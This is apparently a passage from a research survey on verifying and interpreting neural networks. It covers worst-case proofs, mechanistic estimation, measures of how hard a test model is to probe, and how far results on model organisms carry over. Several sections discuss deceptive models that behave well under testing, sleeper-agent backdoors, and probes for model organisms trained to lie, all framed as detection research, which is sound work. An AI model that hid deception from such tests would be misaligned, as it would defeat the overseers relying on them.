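The actual error could be far smaller. In the simplest case, each matrix is a single number with a simple part of 1. If the remainder is +0.1 in five layers and −0.1 in the other five, the true output is 1.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.95, so the error is 5%. If each sign is random, the typical error is √(1.01¹⁰ − 1), or about 32%. But anyone who knows only that each remainder is at most 0.1 in size has to allow for all ten being positive. With large matrices, finding the actual error means multiplying them together, which the short proof was supposed to avoid.

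Even within a single layer, when Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention table separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. They speculated that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, low-rank structure in a large model won't be enough for a short proof, because the proof also has to bound what the low-rank description leaves out.

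### What conventional verifiers can handle

Most work on neural-network verification addresses the narrower question of whether a network can give a wrong answer on any input in a given set, such as all versions of an image in which every pixel may change slightly. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), tools for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning that they never certify a false claim but may fail to certify a true one.

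These tools typically enclose the possible activations at each layer in a simple shape, then check whether the final shape contains a wrong answer. They have a similar cancellation problem. Suppose one neuron computes x and another computes −x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Their sum is always 0, but a tool that tracks only the range of each neuron will allow anything from −2 to 2. Better tools track some relationships between neurons, or split the inputs into smaller sets and check each one, but this takes more computation.

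Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on networks with between 100 and 138 million parameters. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

The largest network's size is a poor guide to what these tools could do for a language model. The 138-million-parameter network is an image classifier, and the problems concerned small changes to particular images. The vision transformer benchmark used networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which its designers kept shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The language benchmark used classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, whose inputs were vectors from a separate language model, so a guarantee about the classifier doesn't cover the language model. One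 benchmark did require guarantees over a control system's whole range of states, but its networks had at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

Some of the networks had also been trained to be easier to verify, so they may be unusually easy tests. Even with such training, a larger network can be harder to verify. In one comparison, researchers trained a standard image classifier and a wider one so that they could prove the classifiers' answers correct under small changes to the image. The wider one was slightly more accurate on ordinary images (85.4% against 83.5%), but the researchers could prove its answers correct for 60.3% of images, compared with 66.0% for the standard one. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images with the wider classifier and 6.6% with the standard one. Width made almost no difference to timeouts for another pair of networks, which the researchers had trained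 to withstand larger changes.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, now mostly studies estimates instead of worst-case proofs. Its *Competing with sampling* describes how the center refocused in 2025 on the more specific goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can.

Researchers calculate a mechanistic estimate from a network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. In the ten-layer example, they might assume that the signs of the remainders are unrelated and predict an output of 1, give or take about 0.32. This estimate is much more informative than the worst-case bound, but it isn't a guarantee, because the output would be 2.59 if training had made all ten remainders positive.

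The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, uses prime factors to show how mechanistic estimation differs from sampling. Suppose we want to know what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. We check 100 of them and find that 60 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 60% for all the numbers. A mechanistic estimate might start by presuming that each number independently has a 50% chance. The 100 checks then give information only about those 100 numbers, so the estimate stays almost exactly at 50%.

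Estimates based on a model's weights matter for safety because a deceptive model might behave well on every test and badly elsewhere. Such an estimate could, in principle, give the probability of a catastrophe before anyone has seen an example. When an estimate's assumptions fail, the Alignment Research Center expects a structural reason, which researchers could find and supply to the estimator as "advice". Nobody has proved that this is always possible.

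The best results so far are for untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) estimates the average output of a network with random weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Drawing N samples is nearly useless for estimating probabilities much smaller than 1/N, but the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

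The method first treats the activations as Gaussian, then tracks the simplest deviations from that. The approximation improves as a random network gets wider, because sums of many unrelated contributions tend to be close to Gaussian. Training can make the approximation worse by making particular, more complicated deviations important. The researchers say they would have to adapt the method to trained networks, so its success on random ones doesn't yet carry over.

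Depth is also a problem, even without training. The Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, ran a public contest on random networks. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a forum post by a participant, covers the first phase, in which the networks had 32 layers. One contestant tested a version of the organisers' method at increasing depths and found that each doubling of depth multiplied the error by a larger factor, from 3.1 at the first doubling to 11.8 at the last. Contestants also found that errors from different layers partly cancelled, so correcting them partway through the calculation could make the final estimate worse. The best entries with published methods relied on sampling, but the entries at the top of the leaderboard hadn't published their methods, so the census can't show what the best possible approach is.

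The second phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports that their entry, which was based on the organisers' approach, ranked about tenth while the phase was still open. So the approach was at least competitive on these wider, shallower networks.

### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

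The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Networks in one family find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence by reading one number at a time and updating a small set of neurons at each step.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Do the researchers understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
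| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

The 10-parameter network divides the possible input pairs into six regions and computes a weighted difference of the two numbers in each. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can be wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal. The calculated error rate is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating it as precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

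The researchers also define full understanding, using what they call surprise accounting. They count, in bits, how unlikely each fact they checked would have been by chance, then add how surprising the network's accuracy remains given those facts. For the 10-parameter network, the signs and sizes of the weights contribute 14 bits, comparisons in the four easy regions contribute 4, and the near-equality in the other two contributes 22, for a total of 40. An explanation is complete if its total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and they think this one plausibly meets that standard.

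The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking every region works only because the network is so small. In the 432-parameter network, the researchers looked for features instead. They found neurons that approximately track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one position left out. Together, these make up 5 of the 16 neurons. Most of the others have denser connections, and the approximation errors matter more in the more complex neurons.

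The researchers used the same idea to hand-build a 22-neuron network that gets 99% of sequences right. They know an algorithm that outperforms the trained network, but still can't explain most of what the trained network does. They would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the accuracy of most of the larger AlgZoo networks as efficiently as sampling does.

### What would count as progress

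Researchers can defend toy models by saying that they are developing a method, not predicting how a frontier model will behave. A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers doesn't have to resemble a chatbot to let them check whether an idea for a proof or an estimate works at all, and they learn from failures too. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so the Alignment Research Center regards understanding the AlgZoo networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that the organisation doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving this kind of structure, and it calls continued failure on toy examples "a huge red flag".

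That is a good reason to do the research, but it gives no assurance about any deployed model. Solving a small case may not lead to solutions for larger ones either, since the results on random networks got better with width but worse with depth.

The Alignment Research Center has set the challenge of estimating the 432-parameter network's accuracy as precisely as sampling does with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be right by luck, so the method has to succeed on average across many versions of the network, made by adding noise to the weights or training with different random seeds. A larger step would be an estimator that keeps working throughout training, with its advice updated as the weights change. Gross and colleagues want to try compact proofs on larger models with feed-forward blocks and on more complex tasks, where there are more opportunities for the remainders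 to compound.

A safety guarantee would also need a mathematical definition of the behaviour to rule out and a description of the inputs a deployed model will receive. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that the Alignment Research Center has spent very little time on either recently.

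## How can the difficulty of a test model be measured?

There is no standard measure of a test model's difficulty. Researchers usually report how well their method scored on the model, but a high score can come from a good method or an easy model. A measure of difficulty would separate the two by describing how hard the model's internals make a detection task when its behaviour is held fixed. The measured difficulty would also depend on the layer, the inputs and the probing method.

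Several existing tools measure part of this.

| Tool | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance and participation ratio | Activations, no labels | Established as descriptions of activity |
| Intrinsic dimension | Activations, no labels | Widely used, but the estimates are in dispute |
| Reverse predictivity, spectral concentration, transfer across conditions | Activations with labels, and a second condition for transfer | Put forward as a set in 2026 and tried on vision models |
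| Random directions | Labelled test examples | Used in some probing studies |
| Untrained or unmodified model | A second model | Established |
| Control labels (selectivity) | Labelled examples | Established since 2019, with known flaws |
| Description length | Labelled examples | Available since 2020 |
| Text-only detector | The text and the probe's labels | Established |
| Deleting directions and retraining | Labelled examples | Established for removing concepts, not for grading models |
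| Counting the labels a probe needs | Enough labels to reach a plateau | Recent for safety probes |
| Varying the training method | Several models with matched behaviour | Recent |

Using these tools together to grade a test model is only a proposal at this stage.

### Counting dimensions

The simplest measures, the participation ratio and the explained variance of the leading components, need no labels. According to Chun and colleagues, if the participation ratio is 20, the top 20 components typically explain 70–80% of the variance. The ratio therefore describes most of the activity but gives little information about the rest. It can still reveal differences that don't show in behaviour, as it did in the networks that Ratzon and Barak trained.

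However, a low participation ratio doesn't mean that a model has organised its activity around anything useful. Kutluozen and colleagues measured vision models on three sets of simple images. The untrained networks had participation ratios of at most 3.8, while the pretrained ones had ratios of 8.7 to 16.6, yet probes generally read the contents of the images better from the pretrained networks. The ratio also doesn't depend on which property a probe is trained to detect.

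Another problem is that the participation ratio counts flat dimensions. Points around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, but a single number, the angle, locates each of them. Intrinsic dimension is meant to count such numbers, even when the surface the points lie on is curved. A popular estimator, TwoNN, uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each of n points to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

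dimension ≈ n / Σ log(r₂ / r₁).

In a high-dimensional cloud of points, the volume around a point grows very quickly with distance, so its second-nearest neighbour is barely farther away than its nearest. The median ratio of the two distances is 2 in one dimension and about 1.035 in 20 dimensions.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applied such estimators to the layers of six language models and reports that the estimated dimension rose to a peak in the middle layers of all six. But Schulte and Rügamer (2026) proved in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next in almost any standard network. A layer can stretch distances by at most some factor L, so points within a distance r of an input end up within Lr of its output. The outputs are therefore at least as crowded around each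 point as the inputs, apart from a constant factor, and the dimension is defined by this crowding at small distances.

Schulte and Rügamer found the same rise, which the theorem rules out, in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They also showed that the estimators underestimate the true dimension by more as it grows. The estimates might still describe something useful, since the theorem concerns arbitrarily small distances and the estimators can only use the gaps between sampled points. But researchers shouldn't take a higher estimate as evidence that a model's activity has more dimensions. A model with a low intrinsic dimension may also still be hard for a linear probe, which can't follow a curve.

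### How much of the activity belongs to the property?

Kutluozen and colleagues proposed three diagnostics that take the property into account. A probe predicts the property from the activations, and reverse predictivity is based on the opposite prediction. If f is an activation vector, f̄ the average vector and f̂ the best linear prediction of f from the property, then

R²_rev = 1 − (average of ‖f − f̂‖²) / (average of ‖f − f̄‖²).

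This is the share of the activations' variance that the property accounts for. It can't always reach 1. A prediction made from r independent numbers varies in at most r dimensions, and no r dimensions hold more variance than the top r principal components. If λ₁ to λ_d are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, from largest to smallest, the ceiling is therefore

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

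Dividing R²_rev by C_r gives the fraction of the attainable variance that the property accounts for. For a yes-or-no property, r is 1, so the ceiling C_r is the first component's share of the variance.

Spectral concentration measures whether the property lies along the leading components, regardless of how much variance they carry. To calculate it, researchers rescale the top r components to equal variance, then average the fraction of each component's variance that a linear function of the property explains. The last diagnostic, transfer across conditions, is a probe's score under conditions it was not trained on, such as images drawn in another style.

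Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the diagnostics on their point-in-a-square networks. At a width of 1,024, probes recovered the position almost perfectly from every network, trained or not, but reverse predictivity differed greatly:

| Network | Reverse predictivity |
|---|---|
| Trained with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.99 |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.78 |
| Untrained | about 0.2 |

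The network trained with the penalty is the one that held 99.57% of its variance in two components.

The other diagnostics were less useful in wide networks. Spectral concentration stayed close to 1 in trained networks, but in untrained ones it rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at a width of 1,024. The transfer test used probes trained on points near the centre of the square and tested on points farther out. Untrained networks did worse than trained ones at small widths but almost as well at large ones.

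Reverse predictivity for the positions of people and animals in generated scenes was 0.18 in the pretrained vision model DINOv3 and 0.02 in an untrained copy. For scenes in one of the two drawing styles, the pretrained model reached 35% of its ceiling and the untrained copy 5%. When a probe trained on one style was tested on the other, the correlation between its predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

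They also compared DINOv3 models of different sizes. From the smallest to the largest, the share of variance in positions that a probe could explain rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while reverse predictivity fell from 0.257 to 0.169. So probes can improve with model size while the property takes up less of the model's activity. Wu and Wei found that safety probes also improved with size in language models. The probed properties could likewise take up less of the activity in those larger models, but Wu and Wei didn't measure this.

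The idealised calculation with two clouds of activations helps show which of these numbers matters for a probe. With equal numbers of true and false statements and clouds six standard deviations apart, the difference between the classes contributes 9 units of variance and each of the k noisy dimensions contributes 1. Reverse predictivity is then 9 / (9 + k), which falls from 0.82 with two noisy dimensions to 0.009 with 1,000. Over the same range, the typical random direction goes from separating the classes almost perfectly to doing barely better than chance. The ratio of reverse predictivity to its ceiling is 0.9 in both cases, because the ceiling falls too, and spectral concentration is also 0.9. Reporting only the ratio or spectral concentration would therefore hide the difference in difficulty.

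Reverse predictivity is also a better warning sign than the participation ratio when the noise is uneven. In the earlier example with one very noisy dimension, the participation ratio of 1.002 suggested an extremely easy model, but reverse predictivity was only about 0.0009. A probe that accounted for the noise still worked, so a low value indicates a hard model only for recipes that can't correct for uneven noise.

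Kutluozen and colleagues list other limits of reverse predictivity and spectral concentration. Both give low scores to a property that lies along a curve, is rarely active or overlaps with the directions of other features. Low scores rule out that a model's main directions are linear in the property, but high scores don't prove that they are. The diagnostics could be applied to language models without changes, but the published tests cover only vision models.

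### Baselines for a probe's score

Anthropic's sleeper-agent study used two of the most useful baselines: random directions and the same model before backdoor training. Only random directions help measure difficulty, because comparing with the unmodified model doesn't show whether the signal was hard to find.

Another common baseline is selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced it for probes of grammar. In the control version of a task such as labelling nouns and verbs, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so that a probe can do well only by memorising words. At labelling parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

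The control task isn't quite a fair comparison, as *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where this comparison was misleading. A method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 percentage points lower than on the real one. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst of the methods compared, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The flaw is the assumption that only the probe could have learned the random labels. A model's activations normally identify the current word, which is all a method needs to look up the word's label.

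Researchers can design the control around a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

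A linear probe may have high selectivity even when the test model is easy. If the model's activations vary in only five dimensions, for example, the probe has little capacity to memorise random labels, which raises its selectivity.

Description length is more useful here because it measures how much data a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender has to transmit a yes-or-no label for each. The sender transmits the first n₁ labels at one bit each, and both train a probe on them. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

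L = n₁ + Σ (−log₂ pᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the later labels.

For example, two probes might both end up giving the correct label a probability of 0.99, but one guesses until it has seen 10 labels and the other until it has seen 500. Sending 1,000 labels takes about 24 bits with the quick learner and 507 with the slow one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies this approach to the grammar probes from Hewitt and Liang's work, including one with low selectivity, and reports that the approach didn't need the tuning that selectivity had required. But the total number of bits depends on the type of probe, and it will be small whenever a shortcut gives the label away.

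A text-only detector trained on the same labels as the probe can find some of these shortcuts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares such detectors with probes that identify what capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified 60.45% correctly in all three respects. Text-only detectors using word counts, short word sequences or sentence embeddings classified 35.91–38.64% correctly. The model's activations therefore contained information that those detectors couldn't get from the text, though a stronger text-only detector might have narrowed the gap.

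### When the format gives the answer away

Shortcuts can be hard to notice even when a probe passes a statistical test. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets, one meant to require deduction, one generalising from patterns, and one choosing the best explanation. A linear probe on layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and a test with shuffled labels confirmed that this was far above chance. The types also formed distinct clusters with different estimated intrinsic dimensions (20.6, 28.5 and 33.6).

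But each type of reasoning came from only one dataset, so a probe that recognised the dataset would get the same score. The datasets differed in vocabulary and style, and one had two answer options while the others had four. Sahoo and colleagues removed from the activations everything they could predict linearly from the dataset's identity, the number of options and the response length. The probe's accuracy then fell to about 33.5%; guessing would give 33.3%.

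Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only format. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because each label corresponds to one dataset. Removing the dataset's identity would therefore reduce a linear probe to about chance even if the model did represent the types of reasoning. They acknowledge that their method may have removed genuine signal, and they leave to future work a milder version that would remove only the number of options and the response length. They also tried to steer the model between types of reasoning and found no significant effect, but used at most 15 questions. The study does show that the perfect score was not evidence for distinct types of reasoning. A better dataset would use the same format for every type, as Wu and Wei did for each label with their minimal pairs.

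### Making the test harder

Researchers can also measure difficulty by making a task harder until the probe fails. One way is to delete directions from the activations and retrain. If w is a direction of length 1, replacing each activation h with

h′ = h − (w · h) w

removes everything along w. A researcher could delete the leading principal components one at a time, or delete the direction found by each new probe, and count the deletions until the score drops below a target.

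Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, deleted probe directions in this way to study how language models represent truth. They trained a probe on many kinds of true and false statements at once, deleted its direction and repeated. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each separated true from false statements of every kind with high accuracy. When a property is stored this redundantly, a probing method can succeed by finding any one of several directions.

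If a probe still works after the leading components are deleted, the property might be present in many places, which makes it easy to find, or it might lie only in small components, which makes it hard to find. A comparison with random directions helps distinguish these cases.

Difficulty can also be measured by counting the labels a probe needs to get halfway to its best score. Wu and Wei found that probes need far fewer labels on larger models. The count also depends on the model family and the probe. With the same type of probe, the constant that sets the label requirement for a given model size ranged from 400 for Qwen3.5 to 3,400 for Qwen2.5.

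Diluting the signal is a further option. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes for demographic attributes such as gender. Researchers often test these on pairs of sentences that differ only in a word like "he" or "she", where a perfect score is easy. In ordinary text, many sentences contain no such word. If a share α of the inputs carries the signal, and the classes are δ standard deviations apart along the best direction, then the highest possible AUROC is

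α² Φ(δ/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(δ/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

The first term covers comparisons where both inputs carry the signal. The second covers those where only one does, with the neutral input assumed to lie midway between the classes. The third covers those where neither does, so the probe performs at chance.

The separation δ can describe a test model better than AUROC, which barely distinguishes models with δ over about 4.4 because it is above 0.999 for all of them. Hai and Li measured δ on the easy pairs in six language models and used it to predict how AUROC would fall as they diluted the signal, without fitting anything to the diluted results. The predictions worked well, but this is limited support for δ, because the formula's predictions differ by only about 0.001 across the measured values, which were roughly 8 to 40. With 30% of inputs carrying the signal, the predicted AUROC is about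 0.75 at both ends of that range.

Hai and Li also derived the smallest share of signal-carrying inputs that a test can detect. For a weakly separated property (δ = 1), a test on 1,000 examples with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection needs about 16% of the inputs to carry the signal. If the share is lower and the probe does no better than guessing, they recommend calling the test underpowered instead of concluding that the property is absent. The same advice seems sensible for a deception probe that finds nothing.

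None of these tests shows whether the difficulty comes from the behaviour or from how it was trained into the model. To find out, researchers have to train the same behaviour in several ways and match how often the resulting models show it, as Szablewski and colleagues did with their quirks. Sheshadri and colleagues also varied the training method in AuditBench, partly so that their results wouldn't depend on one method. A range of scores across training methods is more informative than a score for a single model organism.

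### Two models with the same probe score

Suppose researchers build two model organisms, A and B, that lie equally often about having read a confidential file. In both models, the activations for lies and honest answers are four standard deviations apart along one direction. The activations vary in 5 equally noisy dimensions in A and in 500 in B. All the numbers for A and B are invented or calculated from invented ones using the two-cloud calculation.

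The researchers fit a probe to 2,000 lies and 2,000 honest answers from each model. The AUROC is 0.998 for A and 0.997 for B, which most people would treat as a tie.

The baselines are a text-only detector, which scores 0.55 on both model organisms, and a probe on the original model before it learned to lie, which scores 0.50. Training therefore created a signal in the activations that isn't obvious from the wording. Both organisms pass these checks, which are established practice.

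The researchers then measure how prominent the signal is.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2.8 | 485 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.44 | 0.008 |
| Ceiling on reverse predictivity | 0.56 | 0.010 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUROC of the median random direction | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| AUROC of the best of 1,000 random directions | 0.997 | 0.67 |
| Random directions with an AUROC of at least 0.95 | 23% | practically none |
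| Lies needed for an AUROC of 0.99, with as many honest answers | 2 | about 130 |

Nearly a quarter of all possible directions make a good detector in A, so the probe's score there is almost no evidence about the recipe. In B, the same score is evidence that the recipe can find a direction that we wouldn't find by picking at random.

The difference matters when labels are scarce. With ten lies and ten honest answers, the typical AUROC is 0.997 in A but only 0.85 in B. A developer who tested the recipe only on A might conclude that ten confirmed lies are enough for a real system.

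Deleting the top principal component wouldn't distinguish the models, because the whole signal lies along that component in each model, so both probes would fall to chance accuracy. Spectral concentration doesn't distinguish them either. Real models are unlikely to have such even noise, so the measures would probably disagree more than they do here.

The researchers could then reproduce A's behaviour with another training method, such as distillation from a teacher model. If the new model lied just as often but had measurements like B's, they would know that A was easy because of its training, not because lying about a file is easy to detect. This step and the use of the table to compare test models are the proposed parts of the procedure.

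### Has any measure predicted transfer?

No one has shown that any of these measures predicts whether a recipe that worked on a test model will work on a messier one. The closest result across models comes from Wu and Wei, whose laws predict probe error on the next larger model in a family. But they extrapolated from probe errors on the smaller models, not from a measure of how compressible those models were.

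Ying and colleagues found a measure that correlates almost perfectly with how well probes transfer between kinds of falsehood within a single model. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect several kinds, including false statements about the real world, fiction and logic. Another kind was sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained to detect, and most worked well on the others, but probes for ordinary falsehoods scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies.

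To explain the pattern, they compared the direction a of the probe being transferred with the direction b of a probe trained on the target data. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the target data, their measure is

aᵀΣb / ( √(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb) ).

It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine, which measures only the angle between the directions. The activations effectively filled fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and the ordinary cosine gives the nearly inactive dimensions as much weight as the active ones.

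The formula is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. The target probe is almost perfect there, so another probe whose scores closely match it will also do well, which makes the 98% less surprising. Calculating the measure also requires first training a good probe on the target data, and a researcher with the labels to do that could simply test the transferred probe. The measure can therefore help explain why a probe transferred, but it can't forecast transfer to strategic deception, where trustworthy labels are missing.

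Researchers could test the difficulty measures directly on existing models. The tools that Szablewski and colleagues tried succeeded on some of their matched organisms and failed on others. Researchers could calculate participation ratios, reverse predictivity and random-direction scores for half of the organisms, find which measure best accounts for the failures, and check whether it also predicts the failures in the other half.

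## When is success on a test model evidence about another model?

A method's success on a test model is evidence that it will work on another model only to the extent that a method that fails on the other model would probably fail the test too. To judge that, researchers need to know how alike the two models are inside, but they use test models because they can't check the other one directly. Biologists have the same problem with laboratory animals, and philosophers of science have written about it at length.

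### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists feed a suspect compound to rats because it would be unethical to feed it to people. The result applies to people only if their bodies process the compound in much the same way. Finding that out seems to require knowing what the compound does in people, which would make the rat study unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle, as Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*.

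A developer with a deception detector is in the same position. A high score on a model organism is reassuring if deception looks alike inside the organism and the deployed model. To check this, the developer would need confirmed examples of deception by the deployed model, and could then more simply test the detector on those examples directly.

One response is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least, because they are then aware of the fewest differences.

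*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells through a receptor whose outer part is identical in humans and in the monkeys used for safety tests. Human volunteers received a five-hundredth of a dose that had done the monkeys no visible harm, and it set off a runaway immune reaction, probably because one type of human immune cell carries the receptor and the equivalent monkey cell doesn't. The mechanism that researchers had compared was the same in both species, but humans had an additional one. A deployed model might likewise have a second way of producing falsehoods that the test model lacks, and a probe that detects the shared mechanism perfectly would miss it.

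Researchers can also make the opposite error and reject a treatment because it fails in a test animal. This nearly happened with statins, which lower cholesterol. The first statin, compactin, had almost no effect on cholesterol in rats, and the company that had isolated it nearly dropped it. Its discoverer, Akira Endo, kept studying it and found that rat livers respond by making more of the enzyme that compactin blocks, which cancels the effect. Compactin lowered cholesterol in dogs and monkeys, and doctors now prescribe statins widely.

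### Ways out of the circle

*Models and mechanisms* requires a solution to justify extrapolation between systems that differ in ways that matter, and to work with limited information about the target. The proposed solution, which Steel defends in his book, is comparative process tracing. Researchers break a process into stages and compare the two systems only at stages where a difference is likely and would change the outcome. If the earlier stages affect the outcome only through a single later stage, researchers can start the comparison at that later stage.

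Steel's main example is aflatoxins, a group of toxins that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to them get cancer more often, but that is only a correlation. To find out which animal people resemble, researchers compared how the three species break aflatoxins down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice neutralised the toxins very effectively, while rats and humans didn't. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without experimenting on people or tracing the whole path to a tumour.

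The same approach might work for detectors. Training changes a model, the change alters its activations on some inputs, the activations for deceptive and honest answers separate along some direction, and a probe measures the activations along that direction. Model organisms are most likely to be unusual in the first two steps, because their training data is narrow, and researchers can compare those steps without any examples of deception. In one such comparison, the method used to identify an organism's training topic from its activations on unrelated text revealed little or no readable trace of ordinary chat training. This is a specific reason not to expect the method to work as well on broadly trained models.

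Another strategy is to repeat a test in varied models. Early researchers found that feeding cholesterol to rabbits damaged their arteries, but knew too little about the disease to compare its mechanism in rabbits and humans. They became more confident as the result held in other species, because a peculiarity of rabbits couldn't explain why it appeared in those species too. Rats and dogs were exceptions. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* stresses that researchers should explain such exceptions, which can reveal a mechanism that also matters in humans.

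This reasoning works only if the models' peculiarities are independent. AuditBench's 56 larger organisms provide far fewer than 56 independent tests, because all of them acquired their behaviours through adapters added to the same finished model. A detector would have much stronger support if it also succeeded on distilled students, whose quirks are hard to read with current tools.

Biologists can also appeal to shared ancestry. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, argue that a fruit fly is a specimen of a wider class, and that results about its basic mechanisms of inheritance extend to other species because those species probably inherited the same mechanisms. They consider this kind of inference unique to biology, or nearly so. Two language models fine-tuned from the same base model also share an ancestor, but this supports conclusions only about what both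 models inherited. That might include how they represent false statements, but it doesn't include a quirk that a researcher later added to one of them.

Levy and Currie describe another kind of support, which doesn't require a common ancestor. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the giant nerve fibre of a squid to work out how nerve impulses travel. They thought the mechanism might be general because changes in sodium and potassium were already known to have similar effects in frogs, crustaceans and other organisms. This rough similarity across many species made a detailed result from one species more believable for the others. For detectors, the rough similarity could be that probes for plain false statements work in both models. This would be weak support, because such probes did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies even within a single model.

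Biologists also prepare their animals in ways that closely resemble how AI researchers prepare model organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains that laboratories breed out natural variation so that others can reproduce their results, but this can make the animals less representative. Some researchers now expose laboratory mice to microbes again, much as AI researchers mix ordinary text into a model organism's training data. Medical researchers also often choose an animal because it shows the right symptoms, even if the cause differs. AI researchers do the same when they check only that a model organism misbehaves. This check may be enough for testing a tool that reads outputs, but it is riskier for one that reads internals, where the cause matters.

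### Why success and failure count differently

Suppose a developer thinks a method has a 50% chance of working on a deployed model, then tries it on a test model. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if the method works on the deployed model) / P(result if it doesn't).

The table applies this to three test models, with invented chances of passing.

| Test model | Chance of passing if the method works on the deployed model | Chance of passing if it doesn't | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
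|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| Hard in a relevant way | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| Hard in an irrelevant way | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

Success on the easy model barely changes the developer's belief, because a bad method would probably have passed too, as happens in a very compressible model where most random directions make good probes. Failure on the easy model is strong evidence against the method, but it happens in only about one test in 18. Even ten passes on easy models, if the tests were independent, would raise the developer's belief only to 72%, less than a single pass on the relevantly hard model would.

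Failure on an easy model is this damaging only if the model is easier in every way that matters. Rats were expected to be a reasonable first test for compactin, but their bodies cancelled its effect, which made them an unusually hard one. An AI model organism can also be hard by accident, for example if careless training has damaged the representations that a tool relies on. Before abandoning a method, researchers should therefore find out why it failed, as Endo did.

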